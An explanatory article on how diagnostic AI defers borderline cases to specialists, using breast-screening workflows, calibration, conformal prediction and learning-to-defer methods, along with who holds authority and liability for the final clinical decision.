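# Specialist review of borderline AI diagnoses and responsibility for the clinician's final decision

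## Where AI fits in the diagnostic process

Diagnostic AI systems take medical data about a patient, most often an image, and estimate whether a disease is present. Health services use them on images such as mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), photographs of the retina and pictures of skin lesions. Some systems decide the cases in which their output is clear and pass the others to a specialist, who makes the final decision. Passing a case on is called *deferral*. The cases that should be deferred are *borderline cases*, in which the AI's output is not enough to make the decision, either because it is near the cut-off between positive and negative or because it is unreliable for that patient.

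Breast screening serves well as an example, because screening services had a formal procedure for disagreement between experts before anyone added software to it.

### From image to final decision

Between February and October 2023, the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, ran an AI product named Mia alongside its ordinary work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women. The path of a single examination in Aberdeen shows most of the steps in the diagnostic process.

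A radiographer, who operates the X-ray machine, takes the images. About one in ten examinations fell outside the intended use of the Mia software, and only humans read those. The software computes a result for the rest. Hologic, the manufacturer of another product, says its program gives each suspicious lesion a number from 0 to 100 and then combines the numbers into one score for the whole examination.

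Someone has to set a *threshold*, the score above which an examination counts as positive. In a study of 7,500 examinations that Hologic publicised, a threshold of 65 marked 11.6% as high priority, and that group contained 41.5% of the cancers. Lower thresholds captured more cancers but marked more examinations as high priority. These figures come from a press release, and the sample included 600 cancers, far more than screening would normally find in that many examinations, so they illustrate the trade-off and little else. Mia's vendor had set four thresholds in advance, ranging from the one with the fewest false alarms to the one that missed the fewest cancers.

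Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a positive result in a woman without cancer, and a *false negative* is a negative result in a woman who has it. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer who test negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. How much each kind of error matters in practice depends on *prevalence*, the share of people tested who have the disease. Prevalence is very low in screening, which in England finds cancer in around 9 of every 1,000 women, according to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*.

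Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled nine studies of software working without a radiologist and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. If 100 women in 10,000 have cancer, software with those rates flags 73 of them and about 750 women without cancer, so roughly one flagged woman in eleven has the disease. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with some 106,000 participants. In its control group, two radiologists working without AI had nearly the same sensitivity, 73.8%, but a specificity of 98.5%. Among the same 10,000 women, they would produce about 150 false positives, and one flagged woman in three would have cancer. The difference of six percentage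 points in specificity thus means a fivefold difference in false positives. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different populations, and Ciurescu and colleagues warn that accuracy varies too much between studies to carry over to a new programme.

While Mia ran in the background, two people read each mammogram, a practice called *double reading*. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's guidance for image reading makes this mandatory in England. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, it is also the European standard, whereas a single reader is the norm in the United States. Each reader chooses either to return the woman to routine screening or to *recall* her for further tests. If both see nothing of concern, the case normally closes. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates. Some services also arbitrate when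 both readers want a recall, to keep the recall rate down. The second reader may or may not know the first reader's opinion. The English computer system has a setting for blind reading, but paperwork can still reveal that opinion.

A second reader finds more cancers but also causes false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers, and the second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. An arbitrator, by contrast, mostly sees cases that a reader has already flagged. According to the NHS Breast Screening Programme, arbitration therefore cannot increase sensitivity but can spare women an unnecessary recall.

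In Aberdeen the readers did not see Mia's result while they worked. The service released it only if the software had indicated recall and the readers had not, and the case then went to further human review. This happened 1,345 times. The reviewers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. In the other 1,290 cases they *overrode* the software, meaning their final decision departed from its output. The *final decision* is the clinician's diagnosis or order on which care proceeds, whatever the AI's output. More than half the time, their reason for overriding the software was that earlier mammograms showed no notable change. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up that would show whether any of those 1,290 women had cancer.

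### Four arrangements

Aberdeen's live set-up is one of many. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found many workflows. These fall into four groups when sorted by who makes the decision.

| Arrangement | Who reads the examination | What settles the case | Separate group for specialist review |
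|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises on every case | The usual readers, with the AI's marks on screen | The clinicians' decision | None |
| AI sorts, clinicians read everything | One clinician or more, depending on the AI's output | The clinicians' decision | Cases that get an extra reader |
| AI settles some cases and defers the rest | Clinicians, for the deferred cases only | The AI's output or the clinicians' decision, depending on the case | The deferred cases |
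| AI decides alone | Nobody | The AI's output | None |

**AI as adviser.** Two of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed used AI as an adviser. The screen showed the radiologist marks and a score, and no cut-off score triggered any action. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, regard every commercial breast-imaging AI product as an optional aid. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest adding AI support to double reading and suggest against replacing double reading with one AI-supported reader. Both recommendations are conditional and based on evidence of very low certainty.

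AI can sort examinations by risk to determine how many radiologists read each one, as in the MASAI trial. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, seeing the AI's marks only on those scored 8 or 9, and two radiologists read those scored 10. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian scientific societies have since recommended using AI to choose between single and double reading. A human still decides each case, but the protocol can influence that decision. In MASAI, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of AI risk unless they saw an obvious false positive.

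A case can also go to an extra reader because the AI's output differs from the first reader's opinion, rather than because of a high score. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes workflows in which the AI replaces the second reader when the two match, and a second human reads the case when they don't. This saves less time than might be expected, because the AI's output often differs from the radiologist's reading. In two simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, arbitrations rose by 270% and by more than 300%. Other workflows add the AI's output to two human readings. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, every examination with a score of 10 went to a consensus meeting of two readers and a programme director.

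AI can settle some cases without a human reader. In the more cautious version, it only clears examinations. A Swedish simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues counted every score of 3 or below as negative, a cut-off chosen to remove about half the examinations, and left the rest to two readers. This workflow found 121 cancers, compared with 127 for ordinary double reading. In a less cautious version, AI also recalls patients. A Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues counted scores below 5 as negative, treated scores above 9.989 as recalls, and left everything in between to two radiologists.

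An automatic clearance is more dangerous when wrong than an automatic recall. Clinicians can correct a wrong recall with tests at the woman's next appointment, but a woman who is wrongly cleared sees no clinician until she has symptoms or the next screening round comes. A *confident error*, a wrong output given with high certainty, is therefore most serious at the low end of the scale. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, which tests a two-ended design of this kind, notes that in earlier attempts to clear likely-normal examinations, large savings in workload might come with an unacceptable loss of sensitivity.

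Four of the studies included an AI-only arm as a technical benchmark. Sossavi and colleagues left those arms out of their pooled results because they saw no direct equivalent in clinical practice. Ciurescu and colleagues likewise conclude that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and sorting tool, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

Only sorting and partial settlement, then, produce a separate group of cases for specialist review, and they select different kinds of cases. In MASAI, the extra radiologist read the most suspicious examinations, which the software may have classified with high certainty. In the Danish design, the radiologists read examinations with mid-range scores, which are much closer to borderline cases in the strict sense. Publications on both describe the software as "triage", so readers can easily confuse the two designs.

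### Who counts as a specialist

Here, a specialist is someone with training and a monitored record in the particular reading task. A medical degree alone is not enough, and in England it is not required. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* covers radiologists (doctors who specialise in imaging), breast clinicians, and radiographers at consultant or advanced level. Readers must report at least 5,000 cases a year. A reader who arbitrates alone must work at consultant level and take part in the assessment clinics, where recalled women have further tests. The director of the service must approve the appointment. The European Commission suggests reading between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, with very low certainty.

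Expertise seems to matter even among radiologists. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists read in varying pairs, and the second readers caught 37 additional cancers. Two of the eight were specialised breast radiologists, and they found 25 of the 37. The numbers are small, and some pairs read ten times as many mammograms as others, so reading volume may explain part of the difference.

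A second look by someone without this training is still useful because it guards against other mistakes. A family doctor or a junior colleague can notice that the images belong to the wrong patient, or that nobody entered a lump the woman had reported. But they can hardly give an independent opinion on a faint shadow, and they have little basis for disagreeing if the software has already marked it as harmless. The computer system used in English screening applies this distinction by letting trainees enter their opinions but leaving them out when it calculates the overall result.

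### Authority and liability

Professional rules in breast screening are fairly clear about who decides. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Breast screening pathway requirements* describe the reader who reports an examination as "directly responsible for those results", and the director of the service is accountable for its quality. Schiaffino and colleagues hold that the radiologist may accept or overrule an AI finding without explaining the choice in the report.

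These rules concern *authority*, the power to make the decision that care is based on. *Liability* is the legal obligation to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation, and courts determine it afterwards under the general law. A party can have one without the other. A radiologist who has the final word and reads the images with proper care does not owe damages merely because a cancer appears later. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and a manufacturer may be liable for faulty software even though nobody at the company had any say in the patient's care.

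A patient who sues for *negligence* must as a rule establish four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed her a duty of care, as a clinician who reads her mammogram does.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell below the *standard of care*, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances.
- **Causation:** the breach brought about the injury.
- **Harm:** the injury is of a kind that the law compensates.

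A missed cancer does not prove breach. Some cancers are undetectable at screening and grow before the next round, and the NHS Breast Screening Programme attributes only a very small number of undetected cancers to misinterpretation by a reader. However, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews that found 20–25% of interval cancers, those that come to light between screening rounds, to be visible on the earlier images. But the reviewers, unlike a reader at screening, knew that a cancer had followed. A claim can also fail on causation, for instance if catching the tumour at screening would not have changed the patient's treatment or prospects.

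*Product liability* concerns the manufacturer. In many legal systems, including those of the European Union and the United Kingdom, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong output will seldom be enough to show this, because a system with a sensitivity of 80% misses one cancer in five even when it works as designed.

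Whether a specialist's final decision protects the patient, and whether it leaves the specialist liable, depends on which cases are sent to the specialist, what the review adds to the AI's output, and who is responsible for the outcome.

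## What counts as a borderline diagnosis

In publications on medical AI, "uncertain" can mean at least five things. A specialist can resolve some of these uncertainties by examining the images, but others remain no matter who looks. A service that treats them all alike will refer some cases that specialists cannot settle and fail to refer some that they could settle.

### Five meanings of "uncertain"

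A score may lie close to the decision threshold. For example, a mammogram might show a faint asymmetry and have an estimated cancer risk near the level at which the service recalls women. A specialist can often settle such a case because she has information that the score leaves out, such as the earlier mammograms that the Aberdeen reviewers consulted.

A diagnosis can also be borderline because the patient or the equipment is unlike anything in the training data. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained several models to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. None of the models acceptably classified photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data. An ophthalmologist who knows that camera can presumably grade its pictures as usual, so a specialist is especially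 useful in such cases.

Several models, or several runs of one model, may give different answers about the same image. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian et al., 2026) tested eight AI models on single slices from brain MRI scans of patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. On slices where the reference annotation marked an abnormality, an average of 3.6 models detected one, and all eight did so on fewer than 1% of the slices. A neuroradiologist with the full scan can resolve such disagreement if the abnormality is visible to a trained eye.

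Some images are too poor to grade. HyperKvasir, a public collection of endoscopy images of the digestive tract, includes 131 images of impacted stool. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) excluded them. A specialist cannot see a polyp hidden behind stool and can only order another examination, but software can help spot the problem earlier. *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a glaucoma system that uses an image-quality score alongside the AI's uncertainty.

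Experts may also disagree about the definition of a disease, or about where one grade ends and the next begins. In HyperKvasir, 74 images of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, have an in-between grade such as 1–2. The brain MRI study has a similar problem. Its reference counts the cavity left by surgery as positive, which doesn't quite match the question put to the models about a "tumor or gross abnormality". Another specialist can offer an opinion and decide what to do for the patient, but can't settle the definition.

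### Calibration

Before a service can compare a score with a threshold, it has to know what the score means. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model well *calibrated* if its confidence matches the true probability that its answer is correct. If a calibrated model estimates a 3% cancer risk for each of 100 women, about three of them have cancer.

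The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on separate data. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but, for a yes-or-no question, doesn't change how the cases rank by probability.

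Calibration describes groups of patients, and a calibrated model can be useless for individuals. Software that gave every woman in English screening a risk of 0.9%, the overall rate of cancer there, would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish women with cancer from women without it.

### Entropy and the decision threshold

*Entropy* is a standard way to express how uncertain a probability is. If p is the probability of disease, the binary entropy is

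H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5.

The decision threshold depends on the consequences of the two possible errors. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* uses *threshold probability* to mean the lowest cancer risk that triggers further tests. Let p be the probability that a woman has cancer, B the benefit of recalling her if she does, and C the harm of recalling her if she does not. A recall is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, so the threshold is C / (B + C). A service that recalls women when p is at least 0.03 therefore treats the benefit of one justified recall as about 32 times the harm of a needless one.

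| Estimated cancer risk p | Entropy H(p) | Decision if recall starts at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Clear recall |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | Recall |
| 0.03 | 0.19 | Borderline |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Clear return to routine screening |

The woman with an estimated risk of 0.03 is exactly at the recall threshold, so a tiny change in the estimate would change whether she is recalled. Yet her entropy is low, because the software gives a 97% probability that she is healthy. The woman at 0.5 has the highest possible entropy, which means her diagnosis is very uncertain, but her risk is more than 16 times the threshold and she needs to be recalled for further tests whatever the precise figure.

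High uncertainty and nearness to the threshold are therefore different criteria. If a system deferred every case with an entropy above 0.4, specialists would see the women with risks between about 0.08 and 0.92, and the software would decide the cases near the 0.03 threshold without review. The two criteria select the same cases only if the threshold is 0.5, which implies that a missed cancer is no worse than a needless recall. Wundram and Baumgartner used a threshold of 0.5 in their glaucoma study, so their results do not show the difference.

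### Uncertainty in the case and in the model

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the case itself. *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) lists low contrast and indistinct anatomical boundaries as causes, and notes that more training data cannot remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge that more or better data could fill.

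If the uncertainty comes from the case itself, a specialist may do no better than the software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the human second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI first reader had also missed 32 of those 45.

An *ensemble* can help to separate the two sources. The tutorial *UQMIA* (2026) explains that developers train the same kind of model several times from different random starting points and treat disagreement among the models as the sign of uncertainty. Suppose five models all give one patient a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. For another patient, the five outputs are 0.02, 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 and 0.98. The average and its entropy are the same, but the individual outputs have an average entropy of only 0.31 bits. The remaining 0.69 bits come from the models' disagreement.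 The identical outputs suggest that the image is ambiguous, and a specialist may find it ambiguous too. The conflicting outputs suggest a gap in what the models have learned, which a specialist may be able to fill.

This separation is less clean in practice. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites doubts about whether the separation works on complex medical data. Ensembles also need more computation to train and run, sometimes for a small gain. When Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues ranked endoscopy images by ensemble entropy, the ranking scored 0.786 on a summary measure of accuracy among the retained images, compared with 0.779 when they used a single model's confidence.

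Monte Carlo dropout, a less compute-intensive method, runs one model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It did badly in the glaucoma study by Wundram and Baumgartner. The more images they deferred using this measure, the less accurate the model was on the rest, so they were deferring the wrong images.

### What a conformal prediction set guarantees

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. For a yes-or-no question, the set can contain "disease", "no disease" or both, and in some versions it can be empty. The method works with any model that outputs probabilities.

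*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. The developer takes n patients with known outcomes whose data were not used to train the model. Each patient's error score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If α is the acceptable error rate, the cut-off is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 patients and an α of 10%, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. A woman with a cancer risk of 0.4 therefore gets both "cancer" and "no cancer", while a woman with a risk of 0.03 gets only "no cancer", even if she is borderline for recall.

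The set is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, provided that new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. The share of sets that contain the true diagnosis is called the *coverage*. Coverage is an average over patients, so the chance that a particular patient's set contains her diagnosis may be higher or lower than 90%. For example, software that returned "no cancer" for every woman in English screening would have a coverage of about 99% but would miss every cancer.

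Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder form of this problem in images of skin lesions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other type of lesion, including melanoma.

They also warn against using single-answer sets to decide which cases can be left to the software. With two possible diagnoses, the software can reach 90% coverage by giving a correct single answer to 80% of patients, a wrong single answer to 10% and both diagnoses to the remaining 10%. It can also do so by giving both diagnoses to 90% of patients and a wrong single answer to 10%. The guarantee still holds in the second case, even though every patient with a seemingly clear result has the wrong diagnosis.

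The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a model for colon tissue images many times with different samples and a target coverage of 90%. With samples of ten images, 19% of the calibrations had a coverage below 85%. This no longer happened with samples of 200. A hospital that calibrates once on a handful of cases may well have drawn a bad sample, and it cannot tell this from the guarantee.

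### Confident errors

Most of these measures use only the model's own outputs, so they can't detect an error when those outputs show no sign of it, as can happen when the model gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

Some confident errors occur by chance, even when the software is calibrated. If it gives 10,000 women a cancer risk of 0.1%, about ten of them have cancer, and no rule based on the score can pick them out because everyone in the group has the same score. Other errors occur because the model has learned something wrong or has never encountered the relevant kind of case. Training teaches a model to separate the categories in its training data, but it does not ensure an output near 0.5 for an unfamiliar image. An unusual tumour that resembles healthy tissue can get a very low score. Models in an ensemble may all make the same mistake if they learned from the same images.

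The unusual tumour is a borderline case because the software's output is unreliable for that patient, although the software gives no sign of it. The ten women are not borderline in any useful sense, because 0.1% was a fair estimate of their risk and a service that clears women at that level has accepted that a few will have cancer. The service could find them only by having someone read all 10,000 examinations. Otherwise, no doctor sees the ten women's images, which raises a separate question of liability.

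A model's stated confidence may not show which of its diagnoses are borderline. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues had their eight models give a confidence with each answer. MedGemma-4B's stated confidence averaged 0.95, although it missed more than half of the abnormal slices. Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended on which answer it gave, averaging 0.97 for "yes" and about 0.91 for "no", but for each answer it was practically the same whether the model was right or wrong.

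The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which at most 5% of a model's answers on the glioma patients were wrong. They found none for any model, even though they could choose the threshold after seeing the results. When they allowed up to 10% of the answers to be wrong, they could keep 24.4% of the slices for Gemma-4-12B and at most 2.5% for any other model. Recalibration that preserves the order of the cases would not change these results.

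The results on healthy people were misleading. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on healthy volunteers without deferring anything, but only because it seldom reported an abnormality. It missed 58% of the abnormal slices in the patients. The experiment tested openly available models on single slices, so their error rates are weak evidence about commercial products that analyse whole scans. Still, it shows why a service should test a confidence score on people who have the disease.

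### Patients scarce in the training data

Mehrtens and colleagues use an invented example to show how an average can hide low coverage in one group. If 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, coverage could be 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, and overall coverage would still be above 90%.

Measured results are mixed. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined which rare findings on chest X-rays remained below the threshold in different patient groups. Accounting for these groups when setting thresholds reduced the number of misses, but miss rates remained high. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), by contrast, coverage for skin lesions was fairly stable across most groups, while the size of the prediction sets varied. This is closer to how a good uncertainty measure should behave,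 because harder cases get larger sets. However, the study reports no confidence intervals, so chance may strongly affect its figures for small groups.

A good result for a group of patients across many hospitals may not hold at an individual hospital. You et al. studied models that predict death in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and a second set from a single hospital. They calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. This brought coverage in the worst-served group a median of 1.9 percentage points closer to the target than a single calibration for everyone did. But when they assessed the test hospitals separately, the gain shrank for all three types of model, and for one it became a loss. This is partly because errors cancel out in the pooled data. For example, a hospital with 95% coverage and another of the same size with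 85% average 90%.

Calibrating separately for each group also requires enough patients from each group. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that this is difficult for rare diseases and rare combinations of attributes, and that developers who have the data might do better to use it to improve the model itself.

### New scanners and new populations

If a hospital replaces its scanner or starts serving different patients, the measured uncertainty should ideally rise wherever the software becomes less accurate. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that uncertainty measures are often still somewhat useful after such a change, but seldom useful enough to make the remaining automatic decisions safe.

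Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues tested an ensemble of five models on endoscopy images. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, was 0.994 on images similar to the training data and 0.723 on images with other resolutions. Entropy was still higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so deferring high-entropy cases helped. Accuracy was 68.3% on all the images and 85.2% on the quarter with the lowest entropy, so about one in seven of the cases not deferred would still be wrong. Recalibration on the new kind of images reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036 but did not make the ensemble better at telling abnormal from normal. Resolution may not be the only cause of the drop in performance, because the training set was small and the images could also differ in anatomy or equipment.

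*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added artificial noise and blur to medical images to test software that traces structures in them. Under the strongest distortion, the overlap between the software's outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.764 to 0.186, where 1 is a perfect match. The uncertainty measure's score for distinguishing wrong pixels from right ones fell only from 0.765 to 0.655, where 0.5 is chance. But most pixels were wrong at that level of distortion, and deferring the most uncertain ones did little good.

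Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods on 420 models and eight image tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and retinal photographs from different populations. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and changed images. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures, in this case of textures, to the calibration data worked best. Methods that improved calibration on changed images often worsened it on familiar ones, so a hospital that adopts one may lose some reliability on its existing equipment.

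The most extreme failure comes from a very small study, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026). Eniolade developed five models for chronic kidney disease with data from 400 patients in India and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Coverage was meant to be 90%, but it was between 80% and 98% on the Indian data and between 21% and 25% in Boston. One model gave a single answer for each Boston patient, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The study therefore shows that a coverage guarantee can fail this badly, but it does not estimate how often that happens.

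New calibration data can restore coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. Coverage fell short of the target on images from two other hospitals and recovered once the researchers recalibrated with 1,000 of those images. Coverage also fell short when they changed only the proportion of images with tumours. A service that moves software from a specialist clinic, where disease is common, to screening, where it is rare, would therefore need to recalibrate the software even with the same scanner.

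## How a system decides which cases a specialist must see

An uncertainty score ranks cases, but the service must still choose how many to send to a specialist. That number depends on how serious each kind of error is and how accurately the specialist diagnoses the cases she receives. In practice, it also depends on how many she has time to read.

### Settling fewer cases to make fewer errors

In *selective prediction*, the developer sets a cut-off on a confidence score to decide which outputs are reliable enough to give, and the AI abstains on the other cases. A stricter cut-off usually lowers the error rate among the cases the AI settles, but it leaves more cases for someone else to decide. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which tests an AI agent that proposes diagnoses for hospital patients, measures the fraction of cases kept without review and the fraction of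 those diagnoses that are correct. It calls the first fraction *coverage*, which is a different measure from the coverage of a conformal prediction set.

A service can cap the error rate among cases the software settles, or the share it defers to specialists. Neither limit accounts for how accurately specialists judge the deferred cases. Suppose the software settles 80% of cases with an error rate of 1%, and specialists get 15% of the others wrong. The overall error rate is then 3.8%. If the software would have got only 10% of the deferred cases wrong, using it alone would have given an error rate of 2.8%, so the deferral policy would be harmful despite the low error rate on settled cases.

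### The cost-based rule

A better rule compares the expected loss from each option. In an invented example, a missed cancer counts as a loss of 50, a needless recall as 1 and a specialist's review as 0.3. The software is well calibrated and puts the probability of cancer at p. If it clears the woman, the expected loss is 50p. If it recalls her, the expected loss is 1 − p, because the recall is needless only if she is healthy.

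Without specialists, the software should recall a patient when the expected loss from clearing, 50p, exceeds the expected loss from recalling, 1 − p. This happens when p is above 1/51, or about 0.02. If the software can also defer to a specialist who never errs, at a fixed loss of 0.3, deferring is better than clearing when p is above 0.006 and better than recalling when p is below 0.7, so it should defer every case between those two values.

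Real specialists make mistakes. One with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% misses 15% of cancers and recalls 5% of healthy women, so deferring to her costs

0.3 + 50 × 0.15p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.35 + 7.45p.

This is less than 50p when p is above 0.008, and less than 1 − p when p is below 0.077.

| Probability of cancer p | Clear | Recall | Defer to a perfect specialist | Defer to the 85%/95% specialist | Cheapest with the perfect specialist | Cheapest with the 85%/95% specialist |
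|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Clear | Clear |
| 0.007 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Defer | Clear |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Defer | Defer |
| 0.30 | 15.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.59 | Defer | Recall |
| 0.80 | 40.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6.31 | Recall | Recall |

The lower limit hardly moves because few women at that level have a cancer that the specialist could miss. The upper limit falls sharply because a miss is far worse than a recall. If the specialist clears a woman with a risk of 0.3, and the specialist's errors are unrelated to the software's, the woman still has a 6% chance of cancer, three times the level at which recall becomes worthwhile. She should be recalled even if the specialist clears her, so there is no point in asking for the review. A specialist who saw the estimate of 0.3 could apply a stricter standard before clearing her, but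 the calculation assumes that the specialist reads every case in the same way.

It also assumes that she does as well on deferred cases as on ordinary ones. Deferred cases may be harder for her too, as suggested by the cancers in the previous section that both the AI and the human second readers missed. If her sensitivity on deferred cases were 70% and her specificity 90%, the band would run only from 0.011 to 0.038. If her sensitivity and specificity added up to less than about 131%, no case would be worth deferring under the values assumed here for errors and review.

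In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the general rule, which they credit to Chow (1970), that a system should defer when the AI's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. They distinguish this from *learning to reject*, which ignores the expert's errors. The example with a perfect specialist ignores them too, and the wide band that results shows how misleading that simplification can be.

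*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses data from a study of radiologists and the mammography product Transpara to model a workflow in which the software clears cases below one score, recalls those above another, and leaves the rest to radiologists. In every scenario modelled, this workflow did better than the radiologists alone but worse than the software alone, because the software was much more accurate than the radiologists in that study. With a gap this extreme, sending a case to a human lowers accuracy on average. The result does not automatically apply to a screening service, where readers have earlier images and other information that a reader study may leave out.

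### Learning to defer

The cost-based rule requires an estimate of how often the specialist errs on cases like the current one, which a single pair of percentages can't provide. *Learning to defer* means training a system to choose between deciding a case itself and deferring to a human expert, using data on how well the experts perform. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the problem to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced the training method that many later researchers extended.

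The system learns from past cases, each with an image, the true diagnosis and the expert's diagnosis. It has a classifier, which predicts a diagnosis, and a *rejector*, which determines whether to use the classifier's diagnosis or the expert's. The training objective counts the classifier's errors on the cases the system keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it defers.

If all errors are equally bad and using the expert's time has no downside, the best policy is to defer whenever the classifier's highest probability is no greater than the probability that the expert is right about that image. For example, a classifier that gives "disease" a probability of 0.6 should defer to an expert who is right about 80% of such images, but keep the case if the expert is right about only half.

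Standard training methods can't minimise a count of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, the network has three outputs that add up to 1: disease, no disease and defer. The *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log(output for the true diagnosis) − e × log(output for "defer"),

where e is 1 if the expert was right about that image and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, training raises only the output for the true diagnosis. When the expert was right, it also raises the output for deferral. The more often the expert is right about similar images, the larger that output becomes. In the example above, an ideally trained network would give 0.33 to disease, 0.22 to no disease and 0.44 to deferral, and would therefore defer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best policy, provided that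 there is no limit on the functions the network can represent. Real networks and real data sets are limited, so the proof is no guarantee for a particular hospital.

A simpler approach is to train the classifier on its own, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which this fails. The expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, and the classifier can only separate sick from healthy patients with a straight line. When trained on all the patients, the classifier fits neither group. If it is trained together with the rejector, the system can send the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier to the smaller one.

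The method requires someone to collect the expert's decisions on the training cases, and those decisions reflect the judgment of particular people at a particular time. Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray experiments. The results show that the training works when the expert's pattern of errors is known, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform with real radiologists.

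Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, combined learned deferral with the uncertainty measures from the previous section. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, their model deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a version without uncertainty information. Both versions scored 0.96 on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

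### CoDoC: deferral for software that nobody may retrain

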